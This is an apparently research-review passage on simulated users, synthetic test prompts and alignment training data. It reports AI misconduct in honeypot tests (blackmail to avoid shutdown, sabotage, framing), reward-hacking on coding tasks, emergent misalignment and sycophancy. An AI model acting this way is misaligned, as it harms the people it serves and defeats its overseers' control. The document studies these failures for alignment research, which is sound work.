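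Researchers can also run a model thousands of times on the same situation, which removes most of the noise in studies of people. But they can't recruit hundreds of independent models, so studies that compare models will often resemble the bias study, with precise measurements of very few subjects.

A test predicts better when it shares the right features with the situation it is meant to predict, and this is the finding most likely to apply to models. In the donation experiments, giving the money to a charity made the game look much more like the scene in the square but did not improve the predictions. Having people earn the money first improved them a lot. The researchers could tell which change helped only because they had also recorded what the same people did in the square.

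## How do model-written users and prompts differ from real ones?

Model-written tests can differ from real use in how the users talk and in what they ask for. How users talk is easier to study, because researchers can give a model the same goal as a real person and compare the two conversations. A language model that plays the user is called a user simulator. Developers use simulators to train and test assistants because a simulator can hold thousands of conversations cheaply.

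### Comparing simulated users with real ones

Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, compared 24 simulators with real users. They took 5,000 English conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing from WildChat, whose users probably include an unusual number of programmers. Their method has five steps:

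1. A model reads a real conversation and writes down what the user was trying to achieve.
2. The simulator receives this goal and pursues it in a new conversation with an assistant.
3. Another model describes how the user behaved in each conversation, leaving out the topic. It covers six facets, such as how the user makes requests and how much background the user gives.
4. Software converts each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers, and sorts the descriptions into 500 clusters.
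5. The researchers count how many real and simulated conversations fall into each cluster and calculate how much the two distributions differ.

The simulators had some help. Their instructions said that users make typos, find typing an effort and reveal information gradually.

For the last step, let *P*(*c*) be the share of real conversations in cluster *c*, and *Q*(*c*) the share of simulated ones. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the two shares in every cluster:

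forward KL = KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*c*) × ln(*P*(*c*) / *Q*(*c*))

backward KL = KL(*Q* ‖ *P*) = Σ *Q*(*c*) × ln(*Q*(*c*) / *P*(*c*))

Forward KL is large when real users often do things that the simulator rarely does. Backward KL is large when the simulator often does things that real users rarely do. The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence captures both kinds of error by comparing each distribution with their average, *M* = (*P* + *Q*)/2:

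JS = ½ KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(*Q* ‖ *M*)

With natural logarithms, JS runs from 0 for identical distributions to about 0.69 for distributions with no overlap.

Suppose users fall into just two clusters, terse and chatty. Half of real users are terse, but the simulator is terse only 5% of the time. Forward KL is then 0.83, backward KL is 0.49 and JS is 0.14.

The best general-purpose simulator in the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a JS divergence from real users of 0.246 on coding and 0.466 on writing. GPT-5.4 did nearly as well. The worst, a small Qwen model, scored 0.608 and 0.660. For comparison, Mehri and colleagues matched each real conversation with one from a different real user with a similar goal. The divergence between these two groups was only 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing.

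The gap was much larger on some facets than on others:

| JS divergence from real users | Gemini 3.1 Pro, coding | Other real users, coding | Gemini 3.1 Pro, writing | Other real users, writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the user makes requests | 0.126 | 0.039 | 0.354 | 0.029 |
| What background the user gives | 0.202 | 0.029 | 0.327 | 0.023 |
| How the user responds to answers | 0.279 | 0.032 | 0.494 | 0.030 |
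| Function of each message, described in a sentence | 0.425 | 0.026 | 0.551 | 0.025 |
| Communication style | 0.550 | 0.028 | 0.605 | 0.023 |
| Function of each message, chosen from a list of labels | 0.676 | 0.321 | 0.684 | 0.331 |

The last row is less informative than the others, even though it looks worst, because two groups of real users also differ a lot on that measure. Communication style is the clearest failure. On coding tasks, Gemini rarely reproduced the terse, businesslike users who simply give orders, and it added greetings, thanks and praise that real users seldom offer.

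Several checks support the method. When 15 people saw three descriptions, two from the same cluster, they picked out the one from a different cluster 86.7% of the time. A simple classifier distinguished real users' descriptions from simulated ones with 91% to 99.6% accuracy, depending on the simulator. The ranking of simulators changed little with the number of clusters.

The size of the gap is less certain. When the researchers clustered the users' messages instead of the descriptions, Gemini's divergence on coding fell from 0.246 to 0.109. They argue that raw messages mostly reflect the topic, which the simulator shares with the real user by design. Some of the measured gap may also come from the difference in assistants, because the real users talked to older ChatGPT models while the simulators talked to a Qwen model, and people respond differently to different assistants.

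### Which requests does a model invent?

The study gave the simulators real users' goals, so it measured how the simulators talk but not which requests they would generate. A developer who asks a model to write test prompts from scratch relies on the model for both.

In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia and Gawlik (2026) studied the choice of requests while building a chatbot for a faculty at Warsaw University of Technology. They had Google's Gemini Notebook generate 1,851 questions from the faculty's web pages and documents. They also asked students what they had recently needed to know about their studies and collected 322 questions from 89 of them.

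| | Model-written questions | Students' questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 15.7 words | 6.8 words |
| In the three most common topics | 37.3% | 59.0% |
| About class schedules | 8.3% | 27.0% |
| About the academic calendar | none | 7.5% |
| About internships | 9.7% | 2.2% |
| About thesis procedures | 6.3% | 1.2% |
| No single page gives the answer | none | 49% |

The model spread its questions across the documents, while the students mostly asked about a few practical matters. One student just wrote "Timetable?" Nearly half of the students' questions needed personal details, live information or clarification, or couldn't be answered from a single page. The model wrote no such questions because it started from pages that contained the answers. A test made from the model's questions can't show whether the chatbot tells users when it doesn't have the answer.

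Generating more questions would not have helped much. A random 165 of the model's questions already covered 93% of the topics in the full set, so the rest mostly repeated those topics. The students' questions came from a survey rather than logs, and people may write more briefly on a form than to a chatbot. But logs from other services show a similar difference in length.

*Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?* (Ventirozos, Armitage and colleagues, 2026) compared 118,098 model-written searches for a British car marketplace with 15,304 that visitors typed. The model-written searches averaged 17.6 words and the real ones 4.8. Almost half of the real searches had at most two words, such as "BMW 330i", compared with 0.9% of the model-written ones.

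People who wrote searches for the researchers also differed from real visitors. Their searches averaged 15.0 words when they worked from a description of a buyer, and 9.5 when they made up their own. So part of the problem is that both people and models tend to write fuller searches when writing an example than people do when they just want a car. Handwritten tests probably have the same fault.

Model-written prompts can also be repetitive. Ventirozos and colleagues tried to fix this by varying the instructions they gave to models writing shopping searches. Assigning a personality to the imagined shopper barely changed the variety of word combinations. Asking for particular grammatical forms, such as fragments or bare noun phrases, increased variety on average and made the searches more like real ones, but it also made models more likely to leave out something the shopper was supposed to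 want, such as a price limit.

Shortening model-written prompts isn't enough to make them realistic. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *The Coverage Illusion*, took 1,000 queries from the logs of the Danish national encyclopedia and had models write others from its articles. A typical real query was "Human anatomy", while a model-written one was "impressionism French painting 19th-century style" even after another model had cut it down to keywords. They then compared an ordinary search with a method that takes more compute, in which a model first drafts a hypothetical answer and then searches for text resembling it. Drafting an answer first raised the share of queries for which sources were found by 32.9 percentage points on the model-written keywords, more than twice the 14.2-point gain on real queries.

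These services all answer short searches or questions, but other real prompts can be much longer. *Search Arena* (2025) reports that prompts in WildChat are on average about ten times as long as those people send to chatbots with web search. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that a random sample of real WildChat users was not necessarily more diverse than recent synthetic datasets, partly because many WildChat users only talk about coding. A developer who adds as much variety as possible to make a test realistic could therefore make it less like real use. The comparisons also provide little information about language, since each covers a single service and none measures how often models write in the languages that users do.

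### What the gap does to test scores

These differences matter because assistants often score differently with artificial users than with real ones. Kucia and Gawlik tested three versions of their chatbot's search system. The version that did best on model-written questions put the right page in its top five results 90% of the time. On students' questions, it did so 53% of the time, about the same as the other two. It also took eight times as long as the fastest version, so choosing it based on the model-written questions would have made the search slower for no benefit.

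Conversations give a simulator more chances to affect the result. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles requests from airline and retail customers. A simulator normally plays the customer. In this study, people also played the customer, on the same 165 tasks and with the same agent.

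The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with some of the best-known models. The simulators made the tasks easier by giving all the details at once and staying polite when the agent made mistakes. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15% and 29% of people's messages.

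Simulators also graded the conversations more generously than people did. For example, GPT-5.1 gave the agent much higher ratings for seeming human. Participants considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the test's automatic scoring counted as failures, so the test's success rates don't measure how satisfied customers would be. The participants were playing a role, and customers who had really lost their luggage might behave differently.

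Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, used the retail half of the same test. Changing only the simulator, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5, raised the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. Many published comparisons between agents depend on smaller differences, so two laboratories that use different simulators can't safely compare their results.

The researchers also recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to attempt 18 of the tasks. They chose three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, based on how often the agent had succeeded in five simulated runs. The average success rate was therefore 50% with simulators, and it was 45.2% with American participants. These averages are close because larger errors at individual levels of difficulty partly cancelled out. With Americans, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks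 where it had always failed with simulators, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with simulators. Chance explains some of these differences, since an agent with a 20% chance of success on a task will fail all five runs about a third of the time.

The simulator also represented some people better than others. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulator's average error across difficulty levels was 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant. A developer who looked only at the simulated results would not know that the agent served one group worse.

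The largest gap comes from a medical study. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain doctor-written descriptions of medical problems. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. The researchers also gave the descriptions directly to the models and repeated the experiment with simulated patients.

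| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real people using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People using a chatbot did no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and did worse at naming conditions. This was partly because they left out relevant information, as they did in the first message of 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. The models mentioned a relevant condition in at least about two thirds of conversations, but people often didn't include it in their answers.

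Exam questions and simulated patients, the usual substitutes for real patients, did not predict this. The models usually passed exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while people using it scored below 20%. Simulated patients did better than real participants overall and were a poor guide to which problems people would find hard. Their success at choosing the right action was only weakly related to that of real participants, and their success at naming conditions was unrelated. They also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and medical problem, all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose the wrong one.

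This study tested chatbots from 2024, and today's models are much better at medicine. They may also be better at asking patients for missing details, but higher exam scores wouldn't show that improvement because exam questions already include the details.

All of these studies measure whether an assistant succeeds at a task. The error could go in a different direction in alignment tests, which measure whether the assistant misbehaves. A polite simulator gives a model few reasons to become defensive or to flatter an angry customer, so it might hide some failures. If a simulator states a harmful purpose more clearly than a real user would, refusing might be too easy, or the model might misbehave more than it does in real conversations. Mehri and colleagues did not measure how the gap affects test scores, so their results can't show the direction of the error.

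### Plausible scenarios and common ones

Test writers often try to make up for the lack of real data by asking people whether their scenarios are realistic. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, did this for an alignment test with 904 scenarios, which they wrote by hand or generated with models and then reviewed. In one kind of scenario, a user with a flawed business plan claims experience at a startup accelerator to pressure the model into approving the plan. Five people rated each of 100 scenarios from 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.10 overall and 3.86 for plausibility, which the researchers defined as how likely the scenario was to occur in real AI use.

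These ratings are useful for removing scenarios that make no sense or that no user would write, but they don't measure how often a situation occurs. A rater can easily imagine a founder exaggerating their credentials, and would probably give the scenario a 4 whether it happens once in a thousand conversations or once in ten million. Raters see only a tiny fraction of the conversations people have with chatbots, so they can't know which is right. Details can also mislead them, because giving the founder a name, a business and a deadline makes the story easier to believe even though fewer real conversations will match it.

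Even if every scenario were rated perfectly believable, the set as a whole might not be representative. Of the 904 scenarios, 166 (18%) test for scheming, which includes seeking power and sabotaging long tasks. Each of these could be believable even if such situations make up far less than 18% of real use. Petrova and Burden explain that some scenarios are deliberate attacks that don't represent typical use, so a 90% pass rate doesn't mean that a model behaves well in 90% of ordinary conversations.

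### Can better simulators close the gap?

When Zhou and colleagues told the simulator to act more like a person, with instructions based on what they had learned about how people behave, its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100 on a set of 50 tasks. Some features of its behaviour became more realistic, but others became less so.

Training a simulator on real conversations works better in some settings. In the study by Mehri and colleagues, UserLM-8b, a small model trained on WildChat, had a JS divergence of 0.411 on writing, lower than any general-purpose model. This result probably overstates how well it imitates users, because its training data overlapped with the conversations used to test it. On coding, it did worse than the best general-purpose models. When Zhou and colleagues had it play airline and retail customers, it scored 62.0 for similarity to people,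 against 76.0 for the best simulator, and sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent. Another trained simulator, HumanLM-opinion, nearly matched the best on coding but scored 46.9 as a customer. Training on one kind of conversation evidently doesn't produce a good imitation of users in general.

Developers can also mix simulators, choosing one at random for each conversation. This helps if the simulators make different mistakes. Combining Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.4 reduced the divergence on coding from 0.246 to 0.226, about 9% of the way to the level found between real users. Mixing two simulators that behaved similarly didn't help. Many models behave alike when they play users, so adding more may help little.

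*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright et al., 2026) attributes the difference to the training that turns a language model into an assistant. A pretrained model can write in many different voices, but assistant training rewards one consistent, helpful voice, which makes the model worse at imitating a range of people. The paper tests this on five collections of conversations, including WildChat, by comparing models before and after assistant training. Before the training, human messages were about as predictable to the models as their own messages. Afterwards, their own messages were very predictable to them and human ones much less so.

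Pretrained models have their own problems as simulators, such as wandering off topic or losing track of the user's goal. Kang and colleagues therefore had a pretrained model write several possible messages and an assistant model choose one without editing it. This combination gave the best overall mix of accuracy and diversity in their experiments. It is less clear how much it would help in a full conversation, because their tests mostly asked for a single message in a conversation that real people had started. In a small comparison using full conversations, Mehri and colleagues found that a pretrained model had a divergence of 0.557 on writing, against 0.609 for the same model after assistant training, with both far above 0.020.

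A simulator needs goals as well as a realistic way of talking. Developers with access to logs can take the goals from a random sample of real conversations, as Mehri and colleagues did, so that common requests stay common. To address the remaining differences between simulated and real users, Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then repeating with people a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes both easy and hard cases. If the agents rank differently with people, the developer knows not to trust the ranking from simulation.

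## Should training situations match real use?

Developers could avoid the faults of model-written prompts by training on situations taken from real use. But what a model learns in training can carry over to situations unlike the ones it was trained on, so the case for matching training to real use depends on whether models trained on real situations behave better.

### Training on real prompts

The best-known early evidence comes from InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Most of its training prompts came from customers using earlier versions on the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* compares InstructGPT with models trained on FLAN and T0, two large public collections of language tasks such as classifying a text or answering a question about it. All three models started from GPT-3. On prompts from customers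 who had contributed nothing to the training data, hired judges preferred InstructGPT's replies to the FLAN model's 78% of the time and to the T0 model's 79%.

The researchers gave two reasons. First, public collections favour tasks that software can grade, such as classification and question answering, but these made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Second, the public collections lacked the variety of real users' requests.

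However, the training methods differed too. InstructGPT learned from people's rankings of its replies, while the other two models only imitated example answers. A fairer comparison uses an intermediate version of InstructGPT that had only imitated example answers to about 13,000 prompts. Judges preferred the FLAN model to this version 29.8% of the time and the T0 model 26.8%, although each of those had trained on about a million examples. Even here, the quality of the example answers may explain part of the difference, because OpenAI had paid people to write them.

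In *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of the prompts from that of the answers. They had a model answer the opening messages of real conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chats. They compared the resulting dataset with Magpie, whose prompts were written by a model that was given only the formatting that normally precedes a user's message. In two of the comparisons, the same model had answered both sets of prompts, which were the same size. The scores are from MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 rates replies to 80 sets of questions on a scale of 1 to 10.

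| Training data for Llama 3.1 8B | Real prompts | Model-written prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 examples, answered by Gemma 2 27B | 6.50 | 5.82 |
| 49,052 examples, answered by Llama 3.1 405B | 6.20 | 5.61 |

With the full datasets, real prompts also gave better results for three of four base models. The exception was OLMo 2, which scored 6.49 with real prompts and 6.85 with model-written ones. This may be because only the model-written set contained conversations with several turns. On the first question of each conversation, OLMo 2 did better with real prompts.

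The answers mattered more than the prompts. When Ma and colleagues trained Llama on LMSYS-Chat-1M with the best of the dataset's original answers, which came mostly from weaker 2023 models, it scored 4.15. With new answers from Llama 3.1 405B, it scored 6.82. Replacing the answers gained about 2.7 points, while using real prompts gained about 0.6 or 0.7.

Feuer and Hegde (2025) found the same in *WILDCHAT-50M*. They had more than 50 models answer the prompts in WildChat, then trained copies of one small model on different models' answers. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's replies to those of a reference model, the copies scored from 13% to 41%. The researchers also built a training mixture called RE-WILD, which had only 40% as many examples as the mixture used for Tulu 3, a strong open model, but did better on average across nine standard tests. They mainly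 credit their choice of answering model, and about a third of RE-WILD consists of exam questions and algebra problems, so this result is limited evidence for using real prompts.

None of these projects trained on real requests in their true proportions. OpenAI removed near-duplicates and took at most 200 prompts from each customer. Ma and colleagues removed conversations flagged as toxic and then removed duplicates, which reduced 732,392 conversations to 453,889. Removing duplicates would eliminate almost all of the greetings that are common in a random sample of chats. The results support using prompts that real people wrote, but they don't show that a training set should contain each kind of request as often as users make it. The results also mostly measure helpfulness. Removing toxic conversations makes sense when training for helpfulness, but it discards many of the situations that alignment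 training needs.

### When a kind of situation is missing

Matching matters more for alignment when training omits a whole kind of situation, as it did with Claude 4, whose alignment data contained almost no tool use. Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for its misconduct in honeypot tests:

1. The alignment training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour.
2. Training for other abilities had produced it as a side effect.
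3. The alignment training had a gap, and in situations it didn't cover, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

They favour the third. Pretraining data includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous AIs, so a model that receives a mailbox full of secrets and a threat to shut it down may treat this as the start of such a story and continue it.

If that is right, anything that makes the model's role less like its usual character should make it behave worse. The researchers tested this by changing only the AI's name in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI had a random name than when it was called Claude. Apparently, some of what the model had learned about good behaviour applied to Claude but not to AIs in general. But it still misbehaved quite often under its own name, so the name explains only part of the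 problem.

Two other findings support the same conclusion. Better alignment examples reduced the misconduct, and so did training on stories about well-behaved AIs, which changes what a model expects of an AI character. Misconduct also fell during reinforcement learning, even in a model that had received neither kind of training. That is good evidence against the first explanation, since training that rewards misconduct should increase it. It is weaker evidence against the second, because this run used only tasks meant to teach harmlessness and left out training in other abilities, which is the suspected cause in that explanation. The success of the better examples doesn't prove what caused the misconduct either, since good examples could also outweigh a harmful side effect. The third explanation is the most plausible of the three, but the experiments don't rule out a contribution from the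 second.

An experiment with unused tools gives more direct evidence about the gap. Anthropic's existing harmlessness training tasks covered many topics, but most consisted of a harmful request, or an attempt to trick the model into answering one, with little or no system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, which come before the user's message). The researchers added tool descriptions to some of these tasks and wrote longer, more varied system prompts. They left the user's message unchanged, and the tools were never useful for answering it. A model trained on a mixture that included the altered tasks improved faster on honeypot tests than one trained only on the originals.

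Kutasov and colleagues call the benefit substantial in their introduction and "small but significant" in their results. The second description is probably safer. They also changed the tools and the system prompts together, so we can't tell which helped. Still, tools the model never needed may have made a difference, which is striking. Real agents always have tools and usually have long instructions, so the change made the training look more like real use in one superficial respect.

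Other work suggests that the gap between chat and tool use is common. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that prompts that a model fully refused in text-only chat led to many more violations when it had tools. Sometimes the model wrote a refusal but still made the forbidden tool call. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) found that all its initial models scored poorly on safety in an agentic setting. Safety training in that setting greatly improved their scores, and 84% of the improvement survived later training for helpfulness.

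A gap like this can also hide misbehaviour that developers believe they have fixed. The misaligned model that MacDiarmid and colleagues described in November 2025 had learned to cheat on the coding tasks Anthropic used in training. The cheating led to worse behaviour, including sabotage and cooperation with malicious users. Standard alignment training with chat-style prompts fixed the misbehaviour only in chat-like tests, so a developer who ran no agentic tests would have thought the problem was solved. More varied alignment training was one of three remedies that worked. The others were preventing the cheating and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, which stopped the cheating from generalising to worse behaviour.

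Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, measured a similar effect in GPT-4o. They trained it to write insecure code without warning the user, which is known to make models misbehave in many other ways, such as praising Nazis. They then trained it on 10,000 examples of ordinary, helpful chat. Afterwards it almost never gave a misaligned answer to eight standard questions, such as how to make money quickly. When instructed to format its answers as Python code, it gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often as without that instruction.

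That effect is small, but the researchers found a much larger one when they mixed the two kinds of data instead of using one after the other. A model trained on 20% insecure code and 80% chat gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time with ordinary instructions and 22.3% of the time with code-like ones. Developers' training data is also a mixture, and any bad examples are likely to be a small part of it. A large amount of good chat data can therefore make a model look safe in chat without changing how it behaves in situations the bad examples resemble.

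Training on good examples can make a model misaligned if the training leaves out situations where the same behavior would be wrong. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on 1,000 examples in which keeping or sharing data is right, such as publishing research data so that others can check the results. They then asked the models about cases where it is wrong, such as sharing the personal data of a mobile app's users. The rate of misaligned answers ranged from 0.2% to 2.4% across the models before this training, and from 11.9% to 31.2% afterwards.

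Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably help, but adding 50 good answers to privacy questions brought the rate back to roughly where it had started. These 50 examples made up less than 5% of the training set, which suggests that a missing kind of situation has to be included but can be rare. The size of the original effect may be unusual, because the researchers had a model write privacy questions that closely resembled the training examples. But a similar problem arose with Dolly, an existing public dataset. Training on 391 of its questions about choosing between options, such as which vehicles to avoid if you don't want a flat tyre, made models more willing to choose between job applicants by age, disability or religion.

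### What logs leave out

Logs of real use can help find missing situations, but they contain very few dangerous ones. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the AI might be distorting users' beliefs or values, or leading them to act against those values. The most common severe problem, a serious risk of distorting someone's beliefs about reality, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, so a random sample of 10,000 training conversations would contain fewer than ten examples on average. Situations in which an AI discovers both a plan to replace it and a secret it could use as blackmail must be far rarer, and nobody wants to wait for real cases to train on.

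Frequency is also a poor guide to how much attention a situation deserves. Let *h*(*k*) be the harm done by a failure in situations of kind *k*. With the notation used earlier, where *p*(*k*) is a kind's share of real use and *f*(*k*) its failure rate:

expected harm per situation = Σ *p*(*k*) × *h*(*k*) × *f*(*k*)

Suppose one kind of situation occurs once in 100,000 conversations, but a failure there does 10,000 times as much harm as a failure anywhere else. If the failure rate is the same everywhere, this kind of situation accounts for about 9% of the expected harm. Yet a random sample of 50,000 conversations would probably include no examples of it. A training set of the same size, divided in proportion to expected harm, would include about 4,500.

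Some lessons take many more examples than others, so harm isn't the right guide either. If 50 examples are enough, as they were for privacy, 4,450 of those 4,500 would be better used to teach other lessons. The ideal number depends on how much each further example reduces the expected harm, which a developer can only learn by training models on different mixtures and testing them.

Logs are also out of date, because they show how people used earlier models. OpenAI ran into this problem with the first version of InstructGPT, the standard example of training on real prompts. People seldom sent plain instructions to GPT-3, presumably because it was bad at following them, so the logs contained too few instructions to train on. OpenAI had to ask its hired workers to invent prompts at first. Customers supplied enough real instructions only after a model could follow them.

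Matching past use would not have closed the gap in Claude 4's training either, because people had mostly used Anthropic's earlier models for chat. People can also start using a model differently when its abilities haven't changed. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen much less of a year earlier.

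### Real situations with the wrong scores

Real conversations also include users' reactions, such as clicks on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Developers have an obvious reason to train on these reactions, because they are plentiful and cheap to collect and come from the people the model is supposed to help.

OpenAI did this in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model more sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users even when that made it less honest or its advice worse. The model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

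The update made several changes, including adding a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially judged that together these changes weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the ratings probably increased it. However, OpenAI did not publish an experiment that isolated the ratings' effect, and changes to the model's memory and training data may also have contributed.

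OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The model did well on the standard tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gave the new model to a small share of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results, and later called this the wrong decision.

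This is often the first example people give of the dangers of learning from real use. The A/B test failed because it measured whether users liked the answers, not whether the answers were good for them. The situations were not the problem, since an A/B test uses real users with real requests and so matches deployment about as well as any test can.

Sharma and colleagues found signs of the same problem at Anthropic. Among conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions received more thumbs-up ratings than average. In some, the AI confirmed elaborate stories of persecution. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages that users seemed to send unchanged, and a few users later regretted sending such messages because the wording did not sound like their own. People who rate conversations may differ from those who don't,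 and some users may want to hand decisions to an AI. But a developer who rewarded thumbs-ups in these conversations would be training the model to respond in these ways more often.

Developers can use real situations without using the ratings that come with them. InstructGPT's training prompts came from customers, but hired workers wrote the example answers and ranked the model's replies. This avoids rewarding a model for flattering the person who judges it, but a worker may misunderstand what the customer wanted.

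### The argument for breadth

Some people who work on alignment think developers should train models on a much broader range of situations than real use would provide. Training today consists mostly of small tasks, and developers hope that good behaviour on these will extend to decisions the model has never faced, such as whether to evade human control. But a model could easily learn a rule that works for the small tasks and fails for these larger decisions. They therefore think it is safer to include such decisions in training, and to vary everything that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the scenario's length, format and setting.

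Varied training data can prepare a system for the real world even when it isn't realistic. In a precedent from robotics, researchers taught a drone to fly through real buildings using only simulated images. They varied the furniture, lighting and wall textures in the simulated rooms so much that the drone couldn't rely on any particular look.

The experiments on language models give this argument some support. Adding unused tools and varied instructions to the training tasks improved Claude's behaviour in honeypot tests, even though the tasks still didn't resemble those tests. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that more varied alignment training reduced the misbehaviour that remained after chat training. The advice conversations about ethical dilemmas also helped.

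But variety helps only if it is the right kind. Anthropic's initial chat tasks covered many topics but lacked variety in format. In the experiment by Bakman and colleagues, the general safety examples failed to protect privacy even though they came from a dataset that covers 19 categories of harm. It can also be hard to predict where variety is needed. InstructGPT's training data was more than 96% English, yet the model sometimes followed instructions in other languages and could answer questions about code.

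No training set can cover every situation. A scenario with ten features that each take three values has 59,049 combinations, and real conversations differ in far more than ten ways. A developer who adds variety without knowing which features matter will spread the training examples too thinly. Strange, high-stakes scenarios may also look artificial to the model, which could then learn to behave well only when it thinks someone is testing it.

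Variety also doesn't make up for bad incentives elsewhere in training. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that preventing the cheating worked, but this requires fixing the tasks or how they are scored rather than adding more alignment scenarios.

The evidence favours using real conversations to decide which features the training needs, without matching how often each feature occurs in them. A developer can compare recent logs with the training set to find common features that the training lacks, such as tool use, long instructions or a particular language. The privacy experiment suggests that filling such a gap may take surprisingly few examples. For new uses, logs from early testers can reveal a gap before most users encounter it. Training will still need some model-written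 scenarios to cover situations that are too rare, too dangerous or too new to appear in any log.

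## Does training on model-written scenarios improve behaviour in situations unlike them?

Training on model-written scenarios is only worthwhile if the behaviour it teaches carries over to real situations. Researchers usually check this by training a model on one kind of scenario and testing it on another. Several teams did so in 2026, and most reported large improvements. But nearly all of their tests were invented too, so the results are limited evidence of how the models would behave in real use.

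### Resisting a temptation and explaining why

Kutasov and colleagues first tried to improve Claude Sonnet 4's behaviour in honeypot tests by training it on about 10,000 model-written scenarios of the same type. They used a judge model to make sure that the AI resisted the temptation in every scenario. They then measured how often the trained model would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The average rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%.

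In many of the training responses, the AI did the right thing but barely explained why. In one, an AI that assesses damage to fishing boats could sabotage a rival system. It discusses the safety of the boats at length but rules out sabotage only briefly. The researchers added instructions to the system prompt telling the model to oppose deception, respect rules and leave final decisions to humans, then generated new responses. They deleted these instructions before training, so the training data contained only the scenarios and the better responses. In one of the new responses, an AI tempted to falsify performance data lists its ethical obligations and decides to argue openly that the performance measure is unfair. Training on responses like this cut misconduct to about 3%.

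The next dataset looked much less like the tests. It consisted of the advice conversations, which worked as well as a honeypot dataset 28 times as large. (The sizes below are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.)

| Training data added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Size | Misconduct in honeypot tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Honeypot scenarios, ordinary good responses | 30 million tokens | 15% |
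| Honeypot scenarios, responses with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The training also changed how the model explained its choices. In the blackmail test, an AI with instructions to serve American interests learns that an employee is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Models that choose blackmail often argue that they can't serve their goal if someone shuts them down. After the advice training, the model considered five options, including raising concerns with management, and accepted the decision to wipe it because the company's leaders had approved it.

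A good score on a test means less if the training closely resembled the test. Kutasov and colleagues therefore also used an older version of Anthropic's broad automated audit. The model trained on advice did better overall than those trained on either the small or the large honeypot set. Anthropic also trained a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on honeypot scenarios, and it almost never chose blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no honeypot scenarios in its training. Those two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison between the experimental models is better evidence.

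### How Claude wrote the advice conversations

Claude generated the advice dataset from its constitution, a document in which Anthropic describes the character and values it wants Claude to have. The process had six steps:

1. Divide the constitution into sections.
2. For each section, invent scenarios in which a user wants help with a difficult problem, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content.
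3. Draft the prompt.
4. Review the prompt and improve it.
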